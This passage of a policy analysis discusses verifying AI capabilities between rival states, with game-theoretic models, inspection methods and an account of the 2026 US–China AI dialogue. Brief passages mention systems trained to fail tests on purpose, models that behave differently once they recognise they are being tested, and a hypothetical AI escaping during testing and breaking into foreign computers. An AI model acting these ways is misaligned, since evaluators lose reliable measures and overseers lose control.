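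Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, and the inspections would never have to be perfect. The difficulty therefore comes from the physical details of the weapon and of the places where states make it, rather than from distrust. A weapon that is small, quick to make or similar to a civilian product needs more intrusive inspection. A ban also needs more intrusive inspection than a generous limit, because one hidden weapon matters more when the rival has none than when it has a hundred. Inspection gives away less in a country where private firms own the sites and a free press has already reported most of what the inspectors would see.

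The evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that general limits on arms would have required, because inspectors would have seen how weak its forces were. France insisted on inspections because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count.

During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles failed while inspections seemed likely to reveal too much. They succeeded in 1987, when the two governments thought that risk was smaller and agreed to inspections.

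In the third case, Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so it had a reason to obstruct them even with no weapons to hide. This case doesn't cleanly test the theory, because Saddam also thought the sanctions would never end even if he cooperated.

The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Some of the most expensive rivalries in modern history therefore involved the trade-off, though the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Domestic politics also matters. According to New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control.

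### Would superintelligence be easier to inspect?

AI looks poorly suited to inspection. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how far the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. AI in general is difficult on both counts. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors would have to look closely, and it is so widespread that they would also see much that is unrelated to what they were checking.

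Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this in *The Manhattan Trap* but argue that a project to build superintelligence would be an exception. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, so admitting their existence would give little away. Before it was built, a superintelligence would have no economic uses for inspectors to expose. A state could also keep the machines that train it separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors of one learned nothing about the other.

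The weak point is the claim that outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial development. The companies most likely to build a superintelligence already sell AI, and the same data centre can train a commercial product or a far more dangerous system. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing. States could make the distinction clearer, but they would first have to agree on rules that inspectors could rely on, such as allowing large training runs only at declared sites.

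Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game with the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone. That can't be what they meant, because holding back would then be the better choice whatever the other state did. If those two numbers are swapped, a state does better by holding back when it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

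That low figure comes from assuming that winning the race alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50 percent confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and inspections would have to work by catching cheats in time. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing with payoffs like these. How good the inspections must be therefore depends on what each government thinks victory is worth, which inspectors cannot find out.

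### What Aldria could prove

Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellites with whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that record or restrict their own use. The table applies such methods to particular claims.

| Claim | How Corvia could check it | What else Corvia would learn | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These are our large data centres" | Satellite images and electricity use | Very little | Small or disguised sites, computing rented abroad |
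| "We have this many AI chips" | Counting them and comparing the count with sales records | The layout of the sites | Smuggled chips |
| "No training run used more than this much computing" | Records kept by the chips or by devices attached to them | Aldria's schedule, perhaps some of its methods | How much Aldria gets out of each unit of computing |
| "We have a system that passes this test" | Watching it pass, on a machine both sides have examined | That passing is possible | Whether Aldria has something better |
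| "We have no system that passes this test" | Testing every system Aldria has | Roughly how good they all are | Systems Aldria hid, and abilities the test failed to draw out |

The table leaves out some claims because no inspection could settle them. An unpublished method may be a few pages of notes or an idea in a researcher's head, so Aldria cannot prove that it doesn't have one. It could prove that it has one by explaining it, but then Corvia would have the method too. Aldria's intentions are also soft information, which no inspector can verify.

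It is much easier to prove that Aldria has an ability than that it lacks one. One successful demonstration proves the ability, but no number of failed tests rules it out, because the system may need more computing time or better instructions, or Aldria may have trained it to fail. A state can deter a rival by proving that it can do something, but to reassure a rival it has to prove that it can't, so verified transparency is least reliable for reassurance, the purpose its supporters care about most. Limits on sites, chips and training runs avoid this problem because they restrict what a state could build without requiring anyone to measure what it has built.

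The tests carry their own risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that testing whether a system could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon involves secrets about those weapons. A partner could also plant hidden flaws in jointly developed tools. Even so, they conclude that research on verifying claims about AI may be among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verification for nuclear weapons in their Joint Verification Experiment, which contributed to arms control agreements.

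### What a true statement gives away

Suppose engineers solve all of these problems, and a device that both governments trust truthfully reports that no Aldrian system exceeds level 6. Nothing else leaks. Corvia had thought Aldria equally likely to be at any of ten levels, but it can now rule out the top four.

Suppose that Corvia is at level 5, that it values being ahead of Aldria at 100, and that climbing two levels would take resources it values at 25. Before Aldria's statement, the climb would have raised Corvia's chance of being ahead from 40 to 60 percent, a gain worth 20, so Corvia stayed where it was. After the statement, the climb raises that chance from 67 percent to certainty, a gain worth 33, so Corvia starts climbing. Aldria has proved that it is weaker than Corvia feared, but Corvia speeds up because it now knows how far it has to climb.

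If Corvia is at level 8, it previously saw a 30 percent chance that Aldria was at least its equal. Now it knows it leads by at least two levels. It may slow down and spend more on safety, as the race models predict for a leader who can see a wide gap. But if only the fear that Aldria might be its equal had kept Corvia from attacking or making threats, the statement has removed that fear, and Corvia has a reason to act before Aldria catches up.

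Corvia learns even more if Aldria chooses the level itself. If Aldria wants to reassure Corvia, it will prove the lowest limit it truthfully can, so when it says "nothing above 6", Corvia can conclude that Aldria's best system is at 6. This is the same unravelling, starting from the other end of the scale. The two governments can prevent it by fixing the level in a treaty before either has to make a statement.

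A fixed level creates a different problem if Aldria has to renew its statement every month. In the first month without one, Corvia knows that Aldria has just passed level 6. Bas and Coe found that states watching a rival's nuclear programme tend to attack when the bomb seems imminent, and a missing statement would give Corvia that kind of warning. If the treaty set the limit well below the level that Corvia considers intolerable, the two states would have time to talk before either felt forced to act.

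### Ways to reveal less

One remedy is to make the statement vaguer. Under the Open Skies Treaty, observation aircraft carried only agreed sensors of limited resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying one. Aldria can similarly set a higher limit in its statement about AI. If it proves only that it has nothing above level 9, climbing two levels is worth about 22 to a Corvia at level 5, less than the cost of 25, so Corvia doesn't hurry. But the proof doesn't reassure Corvia much. Vagueness also lasts only if neither side can offer finer proof. Otherwise, an Aldria at level 2 would be tempted to prove its level, and Corvia would start to wonder whether an Aldria that didn't was at a higher one.

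Delaying disclosure protects secrets that lose their value with time. Thurnherr, writing about cooperation between government AI testing institutes, thinks that the American and British institutes should not by default share a model's test results with the others before its release, but could consider sharing them afterwards. In a fast-moving race, however, delay also makes the information less useful to the recipient. If Aldria's best system improves by two levels a year, proof that it was no higher than level 6 a year ago means it could be at level 8 today. Information about chips and data centres stays useful for longer because they change more slowly.

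Governments might be more willing to disclose if their rivals had to do the same. Reciprocity removes the fear of being the only one to open up, which Kreps identified as the main obstacle to openness. But it doesn't remove the transparency-security trade-off, since Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm and inspect each other. Equal disclosures also affect the two sides differently. The laggard learns what level it has to reach, and the leader learns that it has enough of a lead to slow down or attack. If disclosure shows that the two are nearly level, both may cut back on safety.

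The two governments could also give their information to a third party that reports only whether either of them has crossed a line. Thurnherr's advice on what the institutes should share shows how far such an arrangement might go:

- Testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident are safe to share by default.
- Detailed testing methods, forecasts of what AI will be able to do and results from released models need a decision case by case, since a leak could show others how to draw out dangerous abilities.
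- Unreleased models, their trained parameters and reports of break-ins at AI companies should stay out of the network.

Writing about institutes that had chosen to work together, Thurnherr concluded that a secret is likelier to leak the more people hold it, and that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much. A body that served both Washington and Beijing would find the third group of items even harder to obtain, and intelligence services would want to break into it. It would work better for chip counts and records of training runs, because it could keep the details secret and publish only whether both sides were within the limit.

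### Trading knowledge for restraint

A state can also offer disclosure in exchange for a concession. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) models a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the race. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

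In the model, two states do research in each period and sometimes make discoveries, which bring ordinary economic benefits. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. One discovery, unknown in advance, will turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race and permanently benefits the winner and harms the loser. Under the pact, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

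Under the pact, the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to win, and both suffer fewer accidents. Whether they will agree depends on the gap between them. If it is too small, the laggard has a good chance of overtaking and prefers to race. If it is too large, the leader has little to fear from a race and stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one worked case, the pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard breaks it when the gap is one, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three.

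The effect appears when ordinary AI discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being paid, and if they are worth too much, no gap will stop the race. Surprisingly, higher stakes can make agreement easier. In the same worked case, if losing the race does a quarter as much harm, no gap allows a pact, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to pay to prevent it.

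Paying the laggard money would often fail where sharing knowledge works. Under a pact based on money, the gap keeps growing, so the laggard's threat to resume the race fades and the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader instead pays everything up front, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat still matters, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

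The pact doesn't always require each side to see what the other is doing. A laggard that can do research in secret may still prefer not to if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if an accident would be likely and harmful. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. The pact may then collapse through bad luck, because a leader whose research keeps failing may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

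Stafford and Trager worry less about leaders hiding discoveries, since a leader usually can't profit from a discovery it hides. Internal models weaken this argument, because a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research and so profit from a discovery that its rival knows nothing about.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a treaty that offered them nothing in return. The final 1968 text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers were willing to offer this because several countries could have built a bomb within about a decade, and most of the others accepted because they were further from having one. But some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear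 help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

The comparison is weakest for the two leading AI powers. The countries that joined the NPT gave up a weapon the leaders already had, and some relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Under the pact, a great power would give up a race it could still win, in return for knowledge that its rival could stop sharing once the race was over.

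## What the United States and China know of each other's AI

The United States and China have no agreement to verify each other's AI capabilities, and neither lets the other's inspectors into its AI laboratories. Each learns about the other from products on sale, company announcements, satellite images, trade records and spies. These sources give each country a fairly good view of the AI that the other's companies have released, but a poor view of everything else.

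### What each side can see

Americans get their best view of Chinese AI from the open-weight models that many Chinese companies release. Anyone can download and run these models' trained parameters, so American officials can test them without asking the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models this way in 2025. It compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests and found DeepSeek's behind on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more problems. The Commerce Department is not neutral, since it also enforces the export controls on chips for China, but anyone who doubts its results can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests.

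China has a narrower view of American models. American developers mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use the models over the internet, and OpenAI does not offer its service in China. Chinese companies have found ways around this. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) mentions Chinese customers of Microsoft's cloud service who used OpenAI's models to train their own, a practice engineers call distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling US models aggressively, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American companies now guard against distillation, partly by hiding how their models reason, which also leaves Chinese researchers with less to study.

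Each country can watch the other's large data centres from space. These sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and analysts can estimate a site's power from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment. A 500-megawatt site has room for about 330,000 chips if each chip, with its share of cooling and other machinery, needs 1.5 kilowatts, or 250,000 if each needs 2 kilowatts. The pictures don't show whether the owner has filled the building, or whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and his co-authors want inspections partly for this reason.

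Trade records show part of China's chip supply. Chinese companies need American licences to buy advanced Nvidia processors, and the H200 is the most advanced they are allowed. Bessent said on 20 November that they had ordered few of them because China was building its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American officials know much less about the chips China makes itself, because those need no American licence. Chinese officials can learn from American companies' investor reports how much those companies are spending on data centres.

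### Estimates of the gap

Most estimates of how far China is behind compare models that companies have already released. A common method is to count the months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the American model that performed about as well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute had the models look for security flaws, analyse encryption and carry out longer attacks on their own. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish report, describes these as tests of cyber skills only, but NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* treats the results as a measure of AI in general.

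In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware article, reported both figures in late November and suggested that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and distillation was becoming harder.

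Other analysts compare scores. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the best Chinese models 9 percent behind the best American ones in May and 6 percent behind in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3 percent, after DeepSeek released a new model. But on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and the leader scored 65.

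| Estimate by | Date | What it compares | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models with closed models, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the strongest models | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Benchmark scores of the top models | About 3 percent |
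| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2 | 28 percent |

The gaps of 3 percent and 28 percent, reported seven weeks apart, come from different tests, so they don't show that China fell that much further behind. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models do worse. A percentage gap also doesn't show how many months behind China is. If the best score on a test rises by one point a month, a three-point gap equals three months, but if it rises by half a point a month, the same gap equals six.

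The date of an estimate matters too, because the gap is smallest just after a strong Chinese release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released better models. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

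People use these figures to argue about policy. David Sacks, a White House adviser, cited China's progress in July as a reason not to slow American AI with too much regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead could be anywhere from three to nine months, a government that assumed the worst would slow down by no more than three months.

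### What stays hidden

An open-weight model shows the least that a country's developers can do, because its developer may have a better model it has not released, and testers may not draw out everything the released one can do. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, American analysts could be sure that China had a model at least that good, but they couldn't tell whether it had a better one.

Released models are an equally poor guide to the best American developers can do. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system. The company let selected defenders use it first. Unless Chinese spies had found out earlier, Beijing learned of Mythos from Anthropic's announcement, and it could not download the model to check the claim.

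Delays before release can make the measured gap between American and Chinese models too small or too large, and neither government can see both countries' delays. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released six months earlier. If the American company finished its model three months before releasing it and the Chinese company finished its own one month before, the real gap is eight months. If the American company waited one month and the Chinese company four, the real gap is three months.

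A released model also reveals little about how a government uses AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its enemies. Published test scores cannot show how far it has got. Americans have seen some Chinese government use of AI, but only because it ran on an American company's servers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work, and had broken into about four. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own machines, no American company could have observed its use of AI.

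Smuggled and rented chips distort the count of China's computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Chinese companies have also rented powerful chips in data centres in other Asian countries, which counts of chips in China leave out. The Commerce Department moved against these rentals in November.

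The new restrictions may leave China with fewer good chips, but they may also leave American officials knowing less about the chips behind China's best models than when those chips came from Nvidia. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly doing the same with Huawei chips.

Better methods are the hardest thing to observe, and the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 still affects how Americans read the evidence. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still fear a secret Chinese advantage that the tests miss. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States relax, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the problem has more to do with psychology than capability. Her account supports the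 inflammation claim's premise that governments plan for the worst, but it suggests that better measurements alone might not calm them.

### Counting warheads and counting AI

Supporters of verified transparency often have nuclear arms control in mind. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Inspectors could not check AI capabilities the same way.

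AI capability has no fixed unit of measurement. Dodge and Hochberg write that countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and they think inspectors could not usefully check any of these, nor governments cap them. This is too strong for computing, since inspectors could count chips and perhaps record how much computing a training run used. But a chip count would not measure the quality of a country's models the way a warhead count measures the size of an arsenal.

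AI models also become outdated quickly. Kimi K3 fell six places in a ranking in two months. An inspection report that took half a year to negotiate and write would describe models that both countries had already replaced. A warhead count from last year, by contrast, remains useful, because even a warhead from the 1980s still works if engineers maintain it.

Governments own their nuclear weapons and can open their bases to foreign inspectors, but private companies own most AI and may have good commercial reasons to refuse inspection. A company may also have customers in the rival country, or sell the same model to its own country's armed forces and to foreign firms.

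Military and civilian uses often share one system. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning and at noon helps with a phishing campaign, which uses deceptive messages to defraud people. An inspector would find no countable difference between the two uses.

Developers may not know what their own AI models can do. Tests and calculations give the owner of a warhead a fairly good measure of its explosive power, but a developer may discover new abilities in a model months after finishing it, and some models behave differently once they recognise that they are being tested. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, would like American and Chinese experts to work on that problem together.

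Nuclear warheads were harder to count than comparisons with AI can suggest. Cold War treaties mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers because satellites could see them but could not see stored warheads. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at about 45,000 warheads, some 12,000 more than Western experts had generally believed. The large data centres that train the strongest AI models are easier to see than a warhead in a bunker, and Chinese companies publish their models for others to copy, which no nuclear power ever did with its weapons. A rival can therefore see the data centres and some of the models quite well, but has much more trouble telling how good the best hidden system is.

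### The talks of 2026

The two governments discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official AI talks then lapsed. They resumed after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 and the two sides agreed to a new round.

In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (War on the Rocks, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Being part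 of the trade talks gives the dialogue regular meetings and senior officials, but it could also expose it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

Xi visited Washington later that month, and the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the channel is not only for systems far beyond human ability. Neither announcement defines an incident or commits either side to disclose what its systems can do.

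The summit also sped up military talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries would accelerate work on crisis communications, and defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to begin that work. A week later, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the AI dialogue to include an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help each side check its own models but would not show it how the other's models had scored.

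Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) repeats a more general account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, which quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement.

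None of these arrangements includes verification. War on the Rocks reports this about the dialogue and the incident channel, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen agreement. Monitoring it would be very hard, because an inspector who watched an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had weighed the decision or just accepted the computer's recommendation.

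The two governments then set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The quarrel over chips continued, and on 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain".

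### Talking without inspecting

War on the Rocks defends the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notification or a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A 1972 agreement served a similar purpose for encounters between warships. In 1987 the two countries created centres for exchanging notifications, and since 2013 these centres have also handled cyber crises. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

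An incident channel could do the same for AI. Suppose an AI system that an Aldrian company is testing escapes and breaks into Corvian computers. Corvia might take this for an attack by the Aldrian government. If Aldria promptly said it was an accident and explained how to stop the system, Corvia would have a reason to wait. The message would be soft information that Corvia could not fully check, but it would be easier to believe if the instructions worked. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and China came close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because of false intelligence that an AI system had produced. A quick way to ask the other side would be valuable in such a case, even if it revealed nothing about either side's best model.

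Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that European states exchange under the Vienna Document. China suspended its hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If China closed an AI channel during a crisis over Taiwan, both sides would lose it when they most needed it.

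China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a Brookings Institution event in October at which researchers favoured starting small. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, beginning with what was already public. Sheehan hoped for a regular dialogue and technical exchanges that would improve safety without binding either country. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that negotiations would need. All three positions would leave ambiguity about capabilities largely as it is.

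Some former American officials value the talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that talking was how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She wanted to learn about China's successes and failures, and any vulnerabilities the United States might exploit. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported her remarks in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. An official in Beijing who read them would have good reason to send delegates who revealed very little.

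Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, oppose AI arms control altogether. They expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules, and they think China wants an agreement mainly to slow a rival that is ahead. They also argue that verification is nearly impossible for the same reasons that AI is hard to count. They would rather restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking machines and skilled people. They say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing most of their verification argument, based on ideas one of them had developed in conversation with it.

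Their scepticism about measuring capabilities is well founded, but their remedy has some of the same problems. They say inspectors cannot control computing power, yet they want export officials to control it, and they describe smuggling and cloud rental that already evade export controls. They could correctly answer that blocking a few suppliers requires much less knowledge of China than inspecting its laboratories. They also say that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about weapons, which is hard to reconcile with New START's inspections. Their case against binding limits does not show that an incident channel would do harm, since such a channel limits nothing.

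### China's preference for vague numbers

Chinese officials praise the dialogue and ask for cooperation, but their public statements about it focus on risks and human control, not on disclosing capabilities. China warned in a 2021 position paper on military AI that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and weaken trust between states. Beijing thus shares the worry that rivals will misread each other, but its experience with nuclear weapons has led it to a different remedy.

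China has never published the number of its nuclear warheads. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has repeated the promise ever since. Chinese officials have argued that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should disclose and disarm first. The Chinese nuclear strategist Wu Riqiang has explained the military reason for secrecy. For decades China had few missiles, so its deterrent depended on an attacker doubting that he could destroy them all. An attacker who destroyed all 20 missiles he knew of could not be sure there were no others.

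American officials reverse the order. They regard a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as soft information, since China could break it in an hour, and they want numbers they can check. Without such numbers, they make their own estimates. In December 2024, the US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. Earlier that year, China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

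The nuclear argument for vagueness does not fit AI very well. A single missile that survives an attack can destroy a city, so doubt about one missile is enough to make an attacker hesitate. A hidden AI model slightly behind the American ones poses no comparable threat. A better reason for China to keep quiet is the American campaign against its chip supply. Inspectors counting processors in Chinese data centres might find smuggled Nvidia chips and trace them to the seller. This makes the transparency-security trade-off particularly awkward, because the United States wants to cut off China's supply of the chips that the inspectors would be counting.

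China's companies have been more open than its government because free models that customers can run on their own machines win users abroad, including American businesses that want to cut costs. But Gulf News reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. Depending on how officials applied them, these controls could stop companies from publishing the models that worry American officials most, and the United States would then lose its best means of testing them.
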